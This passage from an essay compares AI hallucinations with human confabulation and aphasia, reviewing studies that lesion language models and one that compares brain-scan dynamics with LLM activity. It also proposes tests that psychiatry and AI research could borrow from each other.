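Research on confabulation would have been a better guide. Schnider and colleagues suggested that some confabulation comes from searching a poor memory more widely, which is close to what happened when models reasoned for longer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong. Moscovitch's patient HW likewise supported a false claim about his marriage with a story about adopted children. Zhao and colleagues call the model's behaviour confirmation bias, a term from psychology, and do not mention confabulation. This is the clearest case in which someone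 could have predicted a surprising result from the clinical research, although nobody appears to have done so.

### Does the division predict which remedy works?

If LLMs confabulate because information is missing, supplying facts should help them. If speech recognisers hallucinate despite having a signal, the remedy should be to make better use of the signal or to block output when there is no speech. These predictions are right for some errors:

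| Error | What is lacking | Remedy with some support | Does the division predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM invents a birthday it never learned | Information | Retrieval, or declining to answer | Yes |
| An LLM fails to recall a fact it has stored | Access to the information | Reasoning before answering | No |
| An LLM gives a wrong solution to a logic puzzle | Correct use of the question | Checking the solution | No |
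| Whisper produces a sentence over silence | Correct use of the sound | Further training, or blocking the output | Yes |

The second row covers many errors, since Calderon and colleagues found that large models fail to recall many stored facts unless they reason first. In Kim and colleagues' tests, even outside information corrected only a minority of confabulations. Blocking output also helps both kinds of system, as the Gemini 4 models show when they decline questions.

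A better distinction is Zhao and colleagues' own, between cases in which a model lacks information and cases in which it has the information but fails to use it. This distinction applies to each question rather than to a whole type of system, so two errors by the same chatbot can fall into different groups. It also explains how retrieval can introduce errors. A retrieved document can supply missing information, but the chatbot can misread it, which is the kind of error that the article associates with speech recognisers.

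### What a model of a symptom has to do

For psychiatry, software errors that resemble human errors are weak evidence about how the human errors arise, because very different processes can produce similar output. A computational model is more convincing if a specific change to it produces the symptom and other changes of the same size do not. The model should also reproduce the abilities that patients keep and predict a result that its builders did not use to design it.

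The model Powers and colleagues used for conditioned hallucinations meets part of this standard because it distinguished hearing voices from being ill and could have failed to do so.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) applies a similar standard to aphasia. The researchers disabled 2% of the components in language models, chosen either at random or for their association with a type of aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and sparse. In Wernicke's aphasia, it is fluent but often makes little sense, and the person has trouble understanding others. After random damage, the models still gave mostly coherent answers to "How are you today?" Disabling components associated with Broca's aphasia made the answers minimal or repetitive, and disabling those associated with Wernicke's produced replies such as "You are not an AI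 model." The random damage is a useful control, but replies to one question cannot establish that a stroke disrupts human language in the same way.

Whisper and ordinary chatbots make their errors without anyone damaging them, so they do not offer this kind of comparison. Lindsey and colleagues came closer when they made Claude 3.5 Haiku invent an answer by strengthening its "known answer" features. Researchers could run a similar experiment with patients who confabulate, showing them an invented name several times and later asking who the person is. If familiarity alone can override the check on an answer, the patients should invent more about that name than about one they have never seen.

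### The comparison with aphasia

*Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* (Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) directly compared activity inside LLMs with brain activity. The University of Tokyo team used brain scans, taken at rest, of 234 stroke patients with aphasia, 15 stroke patients without it and 63 people who had not had a stroke.

The researchers divided the cortex into nine networks and recorded whether each was more or less active than the brain's average at each moment. This gives 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, possible patterns. They then fitted a model that assigns each pattern an energy $E$, with common patterns having low energy:

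$$P(\text{pattern}) = \frac{e^{-E(\text{pattern})}}{\sum e^{-E}}$$

The result is like a landscape in which activity rolls between valleys. The researchers simulated movement over this landscape and calculated how long activity stayed in each valley and how often it moved between each pair. They summarised how uneven these numbers were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A value near 0 means all the numbers are similar, and a value near 1 means a few are much larger than the rest.

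Movement between valleys was more uneven in patients with receptive aphasia (here including Wernicke's and conduction aphasia) than in the comparison groups. Patients with more uneven movement tended to understand language less well (correlation −0.53). This is a potentially useful result about aphasia, whether or not the comparison with AI is sound.

The team repeated the analysis on four AI models after grouping their units into nine clusters. The models were ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and a Japanese model related to Llama, all small or old by current standards. The models' Gini coefficients were close to those of patients with Wernicke's aphasia and higher than those of people without aphasia.

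The evidence for a shared process is weak. Only six of the patients had Wernicke's aphasia, so the lack of a significant difference between them and the models means little. The models' valleys were also deeper than those in human brains. The researchers ran ALBERT's activity through the same layer up to 200,000 times and analysed a later stretch, so the model was not producing text.

More importantly, the study did not compare true answers with false ones. If the activity pattern is the same when a model is right, it cannot explain why the model is sometimes wrong. The study also lacked a control such as an untrained network, which might have had similar coefficients. Watanabe and colleagues warn that hallucinations in LLMs and symptoms of aphasia may have different causes, and that LLM output is more coherent than speech in Wernicke's aphasia.

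### Borrowing tests rather than treatments

De Boer and her co-authors accept that the mechanisms differ between LLMs and patients, and that LLMs have no autobiographical memory. These differences weigh against some of their hopes. A treatment acts on causes, so its success in patients is little reason to expect a similar remedy to work in software. For an LLM to serve as a model of a symptom, it must share at least some of the patient's causal structure. A test requires less similarity, because it concerns only how answers relate to questions.

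Psychiatrists already have tests that suit chatbots. Schnider used questions about nonexistent people almost 30 years before the urology study used a made-up disease. The confabulation study counted false answers, correct answers and non-answers separately. Zhao and colleagues recommend doing the same for LLMs, because accuracy alone can hide a rise in guessing.

Psychiatrists could borrow the re-elicitation test in return. A clinician could ask a patient the same question in different but equivalent words over several days and record whether the patient ever gives the right answer. Unlike healthy people, many patients with severe amnesia would not remember the earlier questions. If Moscovitch is right that confabulation often comes from a faulty search, some wordings should lead to the true memory, unless that memory is gone.
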